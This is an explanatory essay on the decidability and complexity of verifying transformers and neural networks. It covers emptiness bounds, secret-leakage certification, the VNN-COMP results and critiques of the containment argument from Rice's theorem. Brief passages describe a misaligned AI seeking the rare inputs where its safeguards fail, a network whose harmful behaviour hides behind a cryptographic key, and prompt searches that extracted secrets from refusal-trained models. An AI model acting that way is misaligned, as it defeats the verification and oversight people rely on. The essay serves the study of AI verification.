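Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, worked out which part of the network needs growing precision. They studied C-RASP, a small programming language. Its programs count how many positions so far meet some condition and compare weighted sums of these counts. For example, a program can recognise balanced brackets by checking that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the totals are equal at the end.

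C-RASP programs are equivalent to masked softmax transformers that have constant precision everywhere except inside attention, where the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the text's length. Yang and colleagues proved that emptiness is undecidable for these programs, even with only two layers. If attention has constant precision too, emptiness is decidable. Keeping the rest of the network at 16 bits therefore doesn't make emptiness decidable if attention can still count without limit. Real attention code may use a longer number format for its sums than for other values, but that format also has a fixed number of bits.

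Their proof also relies on Hilbert's tenth problem. It breaks each equation into steps of the form x = c, x + y = z and x · y = z. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues had shown that the only conditions C-RASP can express on the counts alone are linear conditions and conditions on remainders, so the encoding of x · y = z has to use the order of the tokens.

### Why fixed-width arithmetic makes emptiness decidable

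Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange proved that emptiness becomes decidable if all numbers in the transformer have a fixed width. They first consider softmax or average hard attention without masking, and periodic position codes.

The proof resembles the one by Qiao and colleagues about repeated text, but it removes tokens instead of adding them. With three kinds of tokens and position codes that repeat every four positions, for example, there are only 3 × 4 = 12 combinations of token and position code. Apart from rounding effects, the verdict depends only on the last token and on how often each combination occurs, and numbers of fixed width can distinguish only a limited range of these counts. Any very long text must therefore contain a stretch whose removal leaves the verdict unchanged. Its length is a multiple of four, so the remaining tokens keep their position codes.

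Repeating this cut shortens any accepted text to a length at most exponential in the size of the transformer, where size includes the period and the number of bits. Checking texts up to that length is therefore enough, which puts satisfiability in NEXPTIME.

They also allow arbitrary position codes. With b bits, a code that counts positions must either start again after at most 2^b positions or get stuck at its largest value, so satisfiability is still decidable. But the transformer can now recognise positions that are exponentially far along, so it can accept only staircases of tiles with a specified, exponentially large number of rows. This makes satisfiability NEXPTIME-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can decide it.

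### Counters that reach 2^(2^N)

Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that emptiness and equivalence are EXPSPACE-complete for transformers that use unique hard attention with masking and no other position information. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is hard for it.

Their proof relies on counters written into the text. Consider texts of the form

0000a#0001b#0010c#…#1111b#

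in which the four-bit numbers have to run from 0 to 15 and only certain letters may follow each other. At each #, an attention head finds the most recent earlier # and checks that the number has gone up by one. Another head compares each letter with the one before it. The shortest accepted text has 16 × 6 = 96 tokens. With 20-bit numbers it has about 23 million tokens, although the transformer is only slightly larger.

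To get from exponential to doubly exponential length, the proof uses tilings again. The tiles now form a rectangle with 2^N columns and any number of rows, and each tile is labeled with its column number in N bits. To check a tile against the one in the same column of the previous row, attention selects the rightmost earlier tile in the input with the same column number. A small transformer can therefore check the run of a Turing machine with 2^N tape cells.

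One such machine fills its tape with 0s and counts up in binary until every cell contains a 1.

| N | Tape cells | Numbers to count through |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | About 4.3 billion |
| 6 | 64 | About 1.8 × 10^19 |

The matching transformer accepts only one text, the record of the whole run. This record has length at least 2^(2^N), while the transformer's size grows only polynomially with N.

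For the upper bound, Bergsträßer and colleagues translate each transformer into a formula of linear temporal logic, a language for describing sequences with operators such as "since" and "until". The formula can be exponentially larger than the transformer, and the shortest text that satisfies a formula can be exponentially longer than the formula. The length of the shortest accepted text is therefore at most doubly exponential in the size of the transformer.

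This upper bound holds even if the transformer's arithmetic is exact. Unique hard attention copies the values at a single position instead of averaging, so the network's numbers do not need more bits as the text gets longer. In the undecidable cases above, attention averages over positions and has growing precision.

The lower bound depends on transformers that encode large counters. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that cannot encode such counters and so might be easier to verify. They say the evidence is mixed on whether training can find such compact solutions.

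### Why NEXPTIME and EXPSPACE do not conflict

For fixed precision, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange prove that if a transformer accepts some text, it accepts one of at most exponential length. Bergsträßer and colleagues, however, construct transformers whose shortest accepted text has doubly exponential length. The two results are compatible only because they concern different architectures.

The construction by Bergsträßer and colleagues relies on rightmost hard attention to find the most recent match, however far back it is. The encoders in the NEXPTIME result can't do this. They have no masking, so every position attends to the whole text, and matching tokens with the same position code receive equal weight. Attention therefore blends those tokens instead of picking the latest.

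Bergsträßer and colleagues also showed that satisfiability is in NEXPTIME if masked attention picks the leftmost match instead of the rightmost, which supports this explanation. As described earlier, masked softmax attention at constant precision can recognise the same languages as leftmost hard attention. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that the shortest accepted text for masked softmax transformers at constant precision is at most exponentially long, and that some transformers need texts of exponential length.

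None of these theorems exactly covers current language models, which combine masking and softmax with rotary position codes. But a simple count gives a doubly exponential bound on the length of the shortest text they accept, if the hardware adds up the attention terms from left to right in a fixed number format and rounding makes the position codes periodic. A query of m bits has 2^m possible values, and a machine that reads the text once can keep a running total for each value in every layer. If the totals for one value take k bits across all layers, the machine needs about k · 2^m bits of memory, plus a little for the position within the period. It is therefore a finite automaton with roughly 2^(k · 2^m) states, and the shortest text that an automaton accepts is never longer than its number of states.

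### The length of the shortest counterexample

For all of these models, emptiness is decidable exactly when a computable function of the model's size bounds the length of the shortest accepted text. If such a function exists, a program can compute the bound and try every text up to that length. Conversely, if an algorithm decides emptiness, a program can compute the bound for any given size. It goes through the finitely many models of that size, discards those that accept nothing, and finds the shortest text that each of the others accepts. The bound is the length of the longest of these texts.

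In the undecidable cases, the length of the shortest counterexample grows faster than any computable function of the model's size. This is easiest to see in the tiling construction, where the accepted text records a Turing machine's entire run. Even a machine with five states and two symbols can run for 47,176,870 steps before it halts, and no computable function of a machine's size limits how long larger machines can take to halt.

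*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) proves a similar result about learning. A learner can compute how long its training examples must be to guarantee correct answers on all longer inputs if and only if it is decidable whether two models accept the same texts. For one-layer C-RASP programs, this length grows at most quadratically with the size of the constants in the program. For two-layer programs, Yang and colleagues showed that no computable bound exists.

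The table lists the results by their assumptions.

| Attention | Position information | Precision | Emptiness problem | Shortest accepted text | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average hard | Codes with i and 0 + 1 + … + i | Exact or logarithmic | Undecidable | No computable bound | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
| Average hard or softmax, two layers | None | Exact or logarithmic | Undecidable | No computable bound | Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues |
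| Average hard, one layer | None | Exact | Decidable | Computable bound | Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues |
| Softmax, two layers | Masking | Logarithmic inside attention, constant elsewhere | Undecidable | No computable bound | Yang and colleagues |
| Softmax | Masking | Constant | Decidable | Exponential | Yang and colleagues |
| Average hard or softmax | Periodic codes | Constant | Decidable, satisfiability in NEXPTIME | Exponential | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
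| Average hard or softmax | Any codes | Constant | Decidable, satisfiability NEXPTIME-hard | Computable bound | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
| Unique hard, leftmost | Masking | Exact or constant | Decidable, satisfiability in NEXPTIME | Exponential | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
| Unique hard, rightmost | Masking | Exact or constant | EXPSPACE-complete | Doubly exponential | Bergsträßer and colleagues |

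All of the undecidable rows require attention whose precision grows with the length of the text, and every row assumes that texts can be arbitrarily long. A fixed system has fixed precision and a finite context window, which limits the length of a counterexample, usually to far fewer tokens than these bounds. For a model of size 100, an exponential bound such as 2^100 is about 10^30 tokens.

A very long counterexample can have a short description. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compress a text by writing each repeated passage once, with the number of repetitions in binary. A thousand a's then become one a and a ten-digit number. They proved that if a masked softmax transformer with constant precision, written as a C-RASP program, accepts at least one text, it accepts one whose compressed length is polynomial in the size of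 the program. This reduces the number of candidates from doubly exponential to exponential.

### A checker for an undecidable class

People have built useful tools for C-RASP despite its undecidability. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) translates C-RASP programs into Lustre, a language for control software in embedded systems, so that an existing verification tool, Kind 2, can analyze them. Kind 2 can check whether a program accepts no texts, whether two programs accept the same texts, and whether one program accepts every text that another accepts.

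They tested the method on standard examples, such as balanced brackets. For each example, generating a program from sample texts and verifying it took at most 300 seconds in total. No such tool can succeed on every C-RASP program, but these programs were not designed to encode unsolvable equations. The tool does not yet apply to trained models, because the known translations from transformers into C-RASP work only for certain idealised transformers.

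## What remains hard when inputs and numbers are bounded

A model with a fixed number format and a fixed context window has only finitely many possible prompts, so in principle anyone can find out whether some prompt makes it write a forbidden token by trying them all. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 1,000,000 tokens, there are 100,000^1,000,000 = 10^5,000,000 ways to fill the window. The table shows how long the check would take at a billion prompts per second.

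| Prompt length | Number of prompts | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 10^15 | 12 days |
| 4 tokens | 10^20 | About 3,200 years |
| 5 tokens | 10^25 | About 320 million years |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 10^5,000,000 | More than 10^4,999,983 years |

Most of these prompts are gibberish, but a guarantee against every prompt has to cover them too. A verifier therefore has to rule out huge numbers of prompts at once by reasoning about the network instead of running it on each one.

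Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange examined how hard satisfiability is in general when texts have at most n tokens. This limit makes the problem decidable for the transformers in their undecidability proof. It is NP-complete if n is written as n separate marks, and NEXPTIME-complete if n is written in ordinary digits. The work is the same in both cases, but complexity theory measures it against the length of the question, and a limit of one million takes up a million marks but only seven digits.

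### Logic formulas as networks

The oldest hardness result of this kind concerns ReLU networks, in which each unit outputs max(0, z) for a weighted sum z of its inputs. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether such a network has an input in a given region that produces a forbidden output.

The standard proof of this turns logic formulas into networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x1 or x2 or not x3", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe test networks built this way from random formulas. A network of the same size can work as follows, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

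1. For the clause above, one unit computes max(0, x3 − x1 − x2). This is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.
2. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.
3. Inputs between 0 and 1 must not count as solutions. For each variable x, two more units compute max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The second output adds up these values.

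The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second output 0. The largest formulas in the test set have 100 variables and 500 clauses. The network for a formula of this size has only 700 hidden units, but there are 2^100, or about 10^30, ways to set the variables. A verifier that could quickly handle every small network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

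### Certifying that a model keeps a secret

In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) proved a similar result about language models that have access to a secret. They fix the maximum length of prompts and responses, the decoding rule, and a judge, a program that decides whether a response counts as a leak. The judge can detect translated or encoded versions of the secret if an efficient program can decode them.

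With deterministic decoding, deciding whether some prompt makes a model leak the secret is NP-complete, and certifying that no prompt does is co-NP-complete. The proof constructs a model for which each prompt assigns true or false to every variable in a formula, and the model outputs the secret exactly when that assignment makes the formula true. One prompt is enough to show that a model leaks, but unless NP equals co-NP, some safe models have no short proof of safety that a computer could check quickly.

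Random decoding makes exact guarantees even harder. Suppose no prompt may cause a leak with a probability above 1 percent. Even for a single prompt, a verifier may have to count the random choices that lead to a leak. Feng and Stiller show that certification is complete for a class called co-NP^PP, which theorists believe to be much larger than co-NP. If the only random step is a final draw from a probability table that the model has computed, the verifier can add up the leaking entries, and the problem is in co-NP again. Chat models usually feed each randomly chosen token back into the next calculation, so this shortcut does not apply.

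A tester can estimate one prompt's leak probability by running it many times. A few hundred runs easily distinguish a probability of 1/3 from one of 2/3. The hard part is finding the prompt with the highest leak probability.

### Architectures that are easy to certify

Feng and Stiller also found a type of attention model that an algorithm can certify in polynomial time. In the simplest version, a single attention head covers the whole prompt, and its output determines which of two tokens the model writes. For example, a prompt might have two positions that can each contain "red" or "blue", and the model might leak if the head's weighted average exceeds 0.5.

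| Position | Token | Weight b | Value v | b(v − 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| 1 | blue | 4 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 2 | red | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 2 | blue | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The average is the sum of all b · v divided by the sum of all b. It exceeds 0.5 exactly when the numbers in the last column add up to more than zero. The algorithm can therefore consider each position separately and choose the token with the largest number in that column. Here it picks "red" twice, for a total of 0.1, so this prompt leaks, with an average of (0.2 + 0.9)/2 = 0.55. For a prompt with 1,000 positions, the algorithm compares 2,000 numbers instead of trying 2^1,000 prompts.

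This no longer works with two heads, because each head divides by its own total weight. The worst token at one position then depends on the tokens at all the other positions. The following results assume deterministic decoding, a choice between two output tokens, and exact arithmetic in the averages.

| Attention over the whole prompt | Certification |
|---|---|
| One head | Polynomial time |
| Two heads in one layer | co-NP-complete, but polynomial time if the worst prompt is clearly above or below the threshold |
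| Two layers with one head each | co-NP-complete, even if the worst prompt is clearly above or below the threshold |

The one-head model may also have earlier layers in which each position uses only itself and a few preceding tokens. If there are three such layers and each position uses itself and the two tokens before it, the final output at a position depends on seven tokens, and the algorithm has to keep track of the last six. Six tokens have a million possible combinations with a vocabulary of ten, but 10^30 with a vocabulary of 100,000. The algorithm counts as polynomial only because the theorem treats the vocabulary as fixed.

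Language models have many layers and heads that cover the whole prompt, so they fall outside the easy case. But their operators can put a trusted filter after the model to replace every response the judge would count as a leak. The combined system then cannot leak in any form the judge recognises, and operators can know this without analysing the network.

### A complete check of 4,096 prompts

Feng and Stiller also tested real models on a set of prompts small enough to try in full. They trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, to memorise invented 16-character secrets and then to refuse requests for them. They used three levels of refusal training and eight secrets per level, which gave 48 combinations of model and secret. Each prompt had four parts, such as the request and the form of the output, with eight options for each part, giving 8^4 = 4,096 prompts per secret.

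They ran each of the 4,096 prompts separately with deterministic decoding. In 30 of the 48 combinations, at least one prompt revealed the secret. In the other 18, none did, which proves that these combinations are safe on those prompts but leaves open whether they are safe on others. A separate automated search, which could write different prompts and ran under different conditions, extracted the secret in one of the 18.

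An auditor who tried only 256 of the 4,096 prompts, chosen at random, would on average find no leak in 41 percent of the 30 leaking combinations. Most of these misses would come from 13 combinations in which at most seven prompts leak. If only one prompt leaks, the auditor needs to try 3,892 prompts for a 95 percent chance of finding it. If none of 256 random prompts leaks, the auditor can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that at most 46 of the 4,096 do.

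A method that favoured prompts that shared features with earlier leaking prompts found about 28 percent of the leaking prompts, compared with 6 percent for random choice. But it missed about as many leaking combinations as random choice did, because it had no features to favour until it found a first leak.

### When the same prompt gets different answers

Inference software often saves time by processing several prompts together in a batch. Feng and Stiller repeated the whole check in batches of eight and found leaks in 31 combinations instead of 30. The individual results differed more. A prompt leaked in at least one of the two checks in 2,658 cases, and in 342 of those it leaked in only one. The original models, without the added training, never leaked, but about a third of their 65,536 responses differed between the two checks.

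A likely cause is rounding, because batching can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. In bfloat16, adding two 1s to 256 one at a time leaves 256, but adding their sum gives 258. If two tokens have almost the same score, a small rounding difference can change which one the model writes, and the rest of the response may change as well.

When Feng and Stiller repeated the single-prompt check in the same order and on the same devices, every response was identical, so the models were not behaving randomly. But a complete check covers a finite machine that includes the batch size and the order of the arithmetic as well as the weights. If a commercial server groups requests from different customers, one customer's response may depend on what the others send.

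### What hardness results leave open

These hardness results, like undecidability, apply to classes of instances, not to individual ones. The proofs construct worst cases that encode logic formulas or graphs, so the results do not establish how many steps it takes to check a given trained model.

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) proves that verifying safety is co-NP-complete and infers that checking a powerful AI could take longer than the age of the universe. That is possible, but the theorem does not show that it would happen for any actual system. Yao anticipates the objection that worst cases may be rare and replies that a capable, misaligned AI would search for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail, and that a single failure could be catastrophic.

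This is a good reason to demand a guarantee that covers the worst input. But co-NP-completeness concerns the networks that are hardest to analyse, and a developer only has to verify the network they have. Yao's reply would work if training tended to produce networks that are hard to analyse, which is an empirical question. Someone could also build such a network on purpose. In another proof, Yao constructs one whose harmful behaviour depends on a cryptographic key, so that verifying it is as hard as breaking the cryptography.

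Some hardness results give specific numerical bounds. In a 2002 paper, Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer studied a decidable logical language for statements about whole numbers and finite sets of them. They proved that a circuit that correctly decides every sentence of up to 610 symbols needs at least 10^125 gates, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. The proof uses the fact that functions of n bits far outnumber small circuits, so some function needs an enormous circuit. A short sentence in this language can define such a function and state its value on a given input, so a circuit that decides all the sentences must also compute the function.

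This bound covers a finite list of questions and assumes no unproved conjecture, so it avoids two weaknesses of NP-completeness. But it still applies to circuits that answer every question on the list, and many of those questions are easy. The neural network theorems above include no comparable figure. Nobody knows how to derive one from NP-completeness, because nobody has proved that NP-complete problems are hard.

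### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, researchers often used the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) to estimate how long NP-complete problems take to solve. The hypothesis states that, for some constant c > 0, every 3-SAT algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) time on formulas with n variables. OpenAI then announced an AI-generated proof that the hypothesis is false, and Anthropic followed with its own. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, written o(n).

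Lance Fortnow explains the consequences in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, a 2026 post on the blog *Computational Complexity*. The exponent in OpenAI's algorithm is proportional to n · log log n / √(log n), which is only slightly better than n. With base-2 logarithms and ignoring the constant factor, it is about 0.97n for a million variables and 0.66n for 2^100 variables.

The refutation matters for verification because some lower bounds on verification time assumed ETH. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions and computes a linear function on each, so a verifier can check the regions one by one. If the network has d inputs and ℓ layers with n units per hidden layer, the number of regions is at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d). For a two-layer network with 100 hidden units, this bound is about 10^10 with 5 inputs and 10^100 with 50. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment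 and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) showed that, if ETH holds, no algorithm can in general do much better than checking regions one by one.

| Result | Assumption | After the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Verification is NP-complete or co-NP-complete | None | Still proved |
| These problems have no polynomial-time algorithm | P differs from NP | Still a conjecture |
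| Checking the regions one by one is essentially optimal, from Froese and colleagues | ETH | No longer supported |
| Certifying models with local layers takes exponential time in the number of tokens those layers cover, from Feng and Stiller | ETH | No longer supported |
| Emptiness is EXPSPACE-complete for some transformers with unlimited input | None | Still proved |

The results that relied on ETH may still be true because, as Fortnow points out, the failure of a hypothesis does not make its consequences false. The new algorithm also does not provide a fast verifier. It gives nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating a neural network into 3-SAT probably has the same drawback, because the formula needs variables for the intermediate results of the arithmetic.

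Even for 3-SAT itself, nothing changes in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. No computer could store such a formula. ETH and its refutation both concern what happens as formulas grow without limit.

### What verifiers have proved about actual networks

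Verification tools do well on many networks of modest size. In the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues report on, the tools had to answer 3,373 questions in the main track, mostly about whether a network's output stays within some limit for every input in a given region. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164, or 94 percent. It proved that the property held in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182.

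The best tools calculate bounds on a network's output and split the problem into smaller parts if the bounds are too loose. For example, suppose a tool has to prove that max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1), which the two units from the 3-SAT network compute, never exceeds 0.8 for x between 0 and 1. It can calculate a bound by subtracting the smallest value of the second unit from the largest value of the first.

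| Range of x | Upper bound | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | Split |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | Done |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | Split |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.75 − 0 = 0.75 | Done |
| 0.75 to 1 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | Done |

The three ranges cover every x, so the property holds. Real tools use tighter bounds and can split on the inputs or on whether a unit is active. The number of parts can grow exponentially, which is how the worst-case hardness appears in practice.

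The networks in the competition vary widely in size.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes on average |

The questions about collision avoidance come from work by Katz and colleagues, in which some took days to answer and others never finished. Vibecheck, one of the newer tools, came second with 3,108 answers, although its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

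Larger regions and more accurate networks make the task harder. The organisers report results for six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, using 60,000 questions about whether a slight change to an image could alter its label. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, α,β-CROWN left 5 percent unanswered overall and 14 percent for the worst of the six networks.

These tools are far from being able to verify a large language model. The vision transformers have two or three layers, and their designers kept them small because transformers are hard to verify. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than two million times as many as the vision transformers have. The properties being verified are also narrow. For the vision transformers, the tools have to show that the label stays the same when each colour value changes by at most 1/255.

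The sentence classifiers are the closest to a language application. A larger model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network then classifies the list, for example as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot. The tools verify only the small network, on a region that contains the lists for several rewordings of a sentence. The small network's designers suggest that verified networks of this kind could filter the inputs to larger systems.

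Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the network runs with rounded numbers, so a proof may fail for inputs very close to the limit. In 2026, the organisers tightened their rules for checking counterexamples because two tools could give opposite answers to the same question and both be marked correct. Verifiers can also contain bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN gave one. The competition therefore includes networks for which the organisers already know the right answer, such as those built from 3-SAT formulas.

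### Proofs based on how a network works

A verifier may avoid some of the splitting if someone understands how the network works. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on transformers with one attention layer that had learned to find the largest number in a short list. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithm a network's weights implement.

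Researchers have proved lower bounds on the accuracy of models that take lists of numbers as input. The simplest way is to run the model on every list, but the number of lists grows exponentially with their length. With 64 possible numbers, there are about 17 million lists of length four and 281 trillion of length eight. A proof that uses an explanation of the model can cover many lists at once. In the method that *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes, a program takes the weights and the explanation and calculates a worst-case bound on the model's performance. Better explanations lead to shorter proofs and tighter bounds.

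The main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger models is the part of the weights that the explanation leaves out. A proof has to assume that the errors from these unexplained parts are as large as possible and all point in the same direction. If 100 unexplained parts can each shift the output by up to 0.1, the proof must allow for a total shift of 10, although independent random errors of this size would typically add up to about 1. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to give up worst-case proofs for larger models and settle for estimates of how the errors typically combine, which would not be guarantees.

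## The argument from Rice's theorem to unverifiable AI

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known attempt to apply computability theory to AI safety. It argues that no algorithm could reliably contain a superintelligence, an AI system far more intelligent than any human, but it does not mention transformers. The Max Planck Society's press release about the paper, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, used stronger language, calling control of such a system "fundamentally impossible".

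### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues divide containment into two tasks. A function Harm(R, D) has to decide whether program R will harm people when it runs on input D, which describes the state of the world. A function Control(R, D) then blocks the run if R would cause harm and otherwise allows it. They assume someone has defined harm precisely, and that the system's programming language includes an operation, HarmHumans(), that harms people and finishes in finite time.

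They then prove that Harm cannot exist, using the same construction as the textbook proof of Rice's theorem.

1. Suppose that Harm always stops and is always right.
2. Write a program HaltHarm that takes a program T and an input I, runs T on I, and then calls HarmHumans(). Running T harms nobody, because T has no contact with the outside world.
3. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T halts on I.
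4. Harm could now determine whether any T halts on any I by examining HaltHarm with the input (T, I). No algorithm can do that, so Harm does not exist.

For example, T could search for an odd number that equals the sum of its smaller divisors and stop when it finds one. The even number 6 has this property, since 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. To predict whether HaltHarm would harm anyone, Harm would have to determine whether such an odd number exists, a question mathematicians have studied for centuries.

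To apply this result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent system can simulate a universal Turing machine. As an argument against verification, their reasoning has four steps:

1. The system can run any program.
2. Whether a program is harmless is a non-trivial semantic property.
3. No algorithm can decide such a property for all programs.
4. Therefore, nobody can verify that this system is harmless.

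Step 3 is Rice's theorem. Alfonseca and colleagues do not state step 4 in these words, and they prove only that no single algorithm solves every instance of the containment problem. But they also call total containment impossible in principle, and the theorem has no consequences for a particular AI system without something like step 4.

### A system that can run any program

The ability to run any program does not make a system dangerous or unpredictable in the relevant way. Suppose we change the last line of HaltHarm so that it runs T on I and then prints "done". The new program can still simulate every Turing machine, but it never harms anyone. Alfonseca and colleagues treat a superintelligent machine as, in effect, a "super-set of the Turing machines" because it can simulate them all. But a system that can simulate every program is still one program, and it may have properties that the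 simulated programs lack.

Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge also question this step in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They argue that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but people choose their calculations for a reason. This reply is weaker for agents that write and run their own code, as many now do.

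HaltHarm is a single program, but no algorithm can predict, for every input, whether the run will cause harm. A developer who wants to release a system usually asks whether it is harmless on all inputs, which is a single yes-or-no question. For HaltHarm, the answer is clearly no, because some programs halt.

### Harmlessness as a semantic property

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that Rice's theorem covers only what a program computes, while safety may also depend on how it computes it. A machine could write a secret on its tape, erase it, and then do its normal work. It would compute the same function as a machine that never writes the secret, but anyone watching the tape could learn the secret. If containment means keeping the secret from such observers, then containment is not a semantic property. Fox also suggests that a moral machine would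 have to decide quickly. Software that steers a bus towards a cliff edge while it deliberates is not acting morally, even if it would eventually choose the right action.

Fox agrees that harmlessness is undecidable as Alfonseca and colleagues define it. The objection does not help much with other definitions, because questions about how a program works, such as Turing's printing problem, can be undecidable too.

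Harmlessness can still be undecidable when programs have a time limit, if the limit grows with the input. Suppose a program reads an input of length n, runs a Turing machine T for n steps, and causes harm if T has halted by then. The program always stops quickly, but it is harmful on some input if and only if T halts. Deciding whether such programs are harmless on all inputs would therefore solve the halting problem.

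A bigger problem with step 2 is that harm depends on the world as well as the program. The same sentence about medicine can help one reader and injure another. Alfonseca and colleagues deal with this by including the state of the world in the input and assuming a perfect definition of harm. Their theorem therefore covers an idealised problem in which the hardest part of the specification is already written.

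### From every program to this one

The argument's main flaw is the move from step 3 to step 4. CSER illustrates this flaw with a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Anyone can see what this program will do, although no algorithm can predict what every program will do. Similarly, people have proved Pythagoras' theorem, although no algorithm can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

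Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this distinction, writing that the halting theorem does not rule out predicting particular programs, and they give busy beavers as an example. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that, among all machines with the same number of states that eventually halt, leaves the most symbols on an initially blank tape. No algorithm can identify the busy beavers for every number of states, but this does not prevent people from finding them for any given number. When the paper came out, the five-state case was still open because nobody had proved that about 40 of the machines would run forever. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge determined whether each five-state machine halts, with a proof checked by the software Coq. The collaboration used several programs that each recognised certain kinds of endless behaviour, and about a dozen machines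 needed individual proofs.

Some individual programs are harmless but cannot be proved harmless from a given set of axioms. Let T be a program that lists everything that follows from the axioms and halts if it finds a contradiction. HaltHarm with T as its input is harmless exactly when the axioms are consistent. Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem shows that consistent axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove their own consistency. They therefore cannot prove that this run is harmless, even though it is. Stronger axioms may prove it, but there will be another harmless program that they cannot prove harmless. This shows that unprovable cases exist, but not that any AI system people want to use is one of them.

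Step 4 also leaves out the fact that a deployed system has finite memory and runs for a limited time, which makes its behaviour decidable in principle. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, reply that checking one finite computer takes a much larger one, which would need checking by a still larger one, and so on. This is a problem for exhaustive checking, but a proof can cover a huge number of states at once, and a small program can check the proof. The same program can check proofs about many systems, so the series of ever larger computers isn't needed.

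Melo and colleagues propose limiting the number of steps a system can take, so that a verifier has far fewer possibilities to check. They suggest that 2^80 states would be tractable, compared with the 2^1,000,000 states of a machine with a million bits of memory. But checking 2^80 states at a billion per second would still take 38 million years. They also claim that guaranteeing that a system halts makes its other properties decidable. This is true of their networks because the inputs have a fixed size, but it is not true in general, and the program above that runs T for n steps is a counterexample.

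Gumbau Mezquita (2026) offers a more ambitious defence in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepting that finite systems are decidable but arguing that safety has to hold on every possible finite hardware configuration. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary statement of first-order logic is true in all finite structures. His proof translates any Turing machine into a statement that is true in some finite structure exactly when the machine halts.

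However, this result is also about a class, the class of all such statements. A developer needs to prove only one of them, and people often prove that a program works at every size. For example, a proof by induction can show that a sorting program correctly sorts lists of any length. Gumbau Mezquita adds that checking even a single finite structure is PSPACE-hard in the worst case. But that worst case ranges over all possible specifications, while a developer has a particular one to check.

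### Verifiers that can answer "unknown"

An article in Synced (2021) quotes Iyad Rahwan, who co-wrote the paper, as saying that people would not know whether a containment algorithm was still analysing a threat or had stopped to contain it. A timer solves this problem. If the verifier has not found a proof after an hour, it returns "unknown", and the operator does not run the program. The verifier can still be sound no matter how often it returns "unknown".

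A simple verifier of this kind works for the programs in the paper. It certifies a program as harmless if the operation HarmHumans() does not appear in its code, and returns "unknown" otherwise.

| Program | Does it harm anyone? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Print "I am not dangerous" | No | Harmless |
| Run T on I, then print "done" | No | Harmless |
| If 2 + 2 = 5, call HarmHumans() | No | Unknown |
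| Run T on I, then call HarmHumans() | Only if T halts on I | Unknown |
| Call HarmHumans() | Yes | Unknown |

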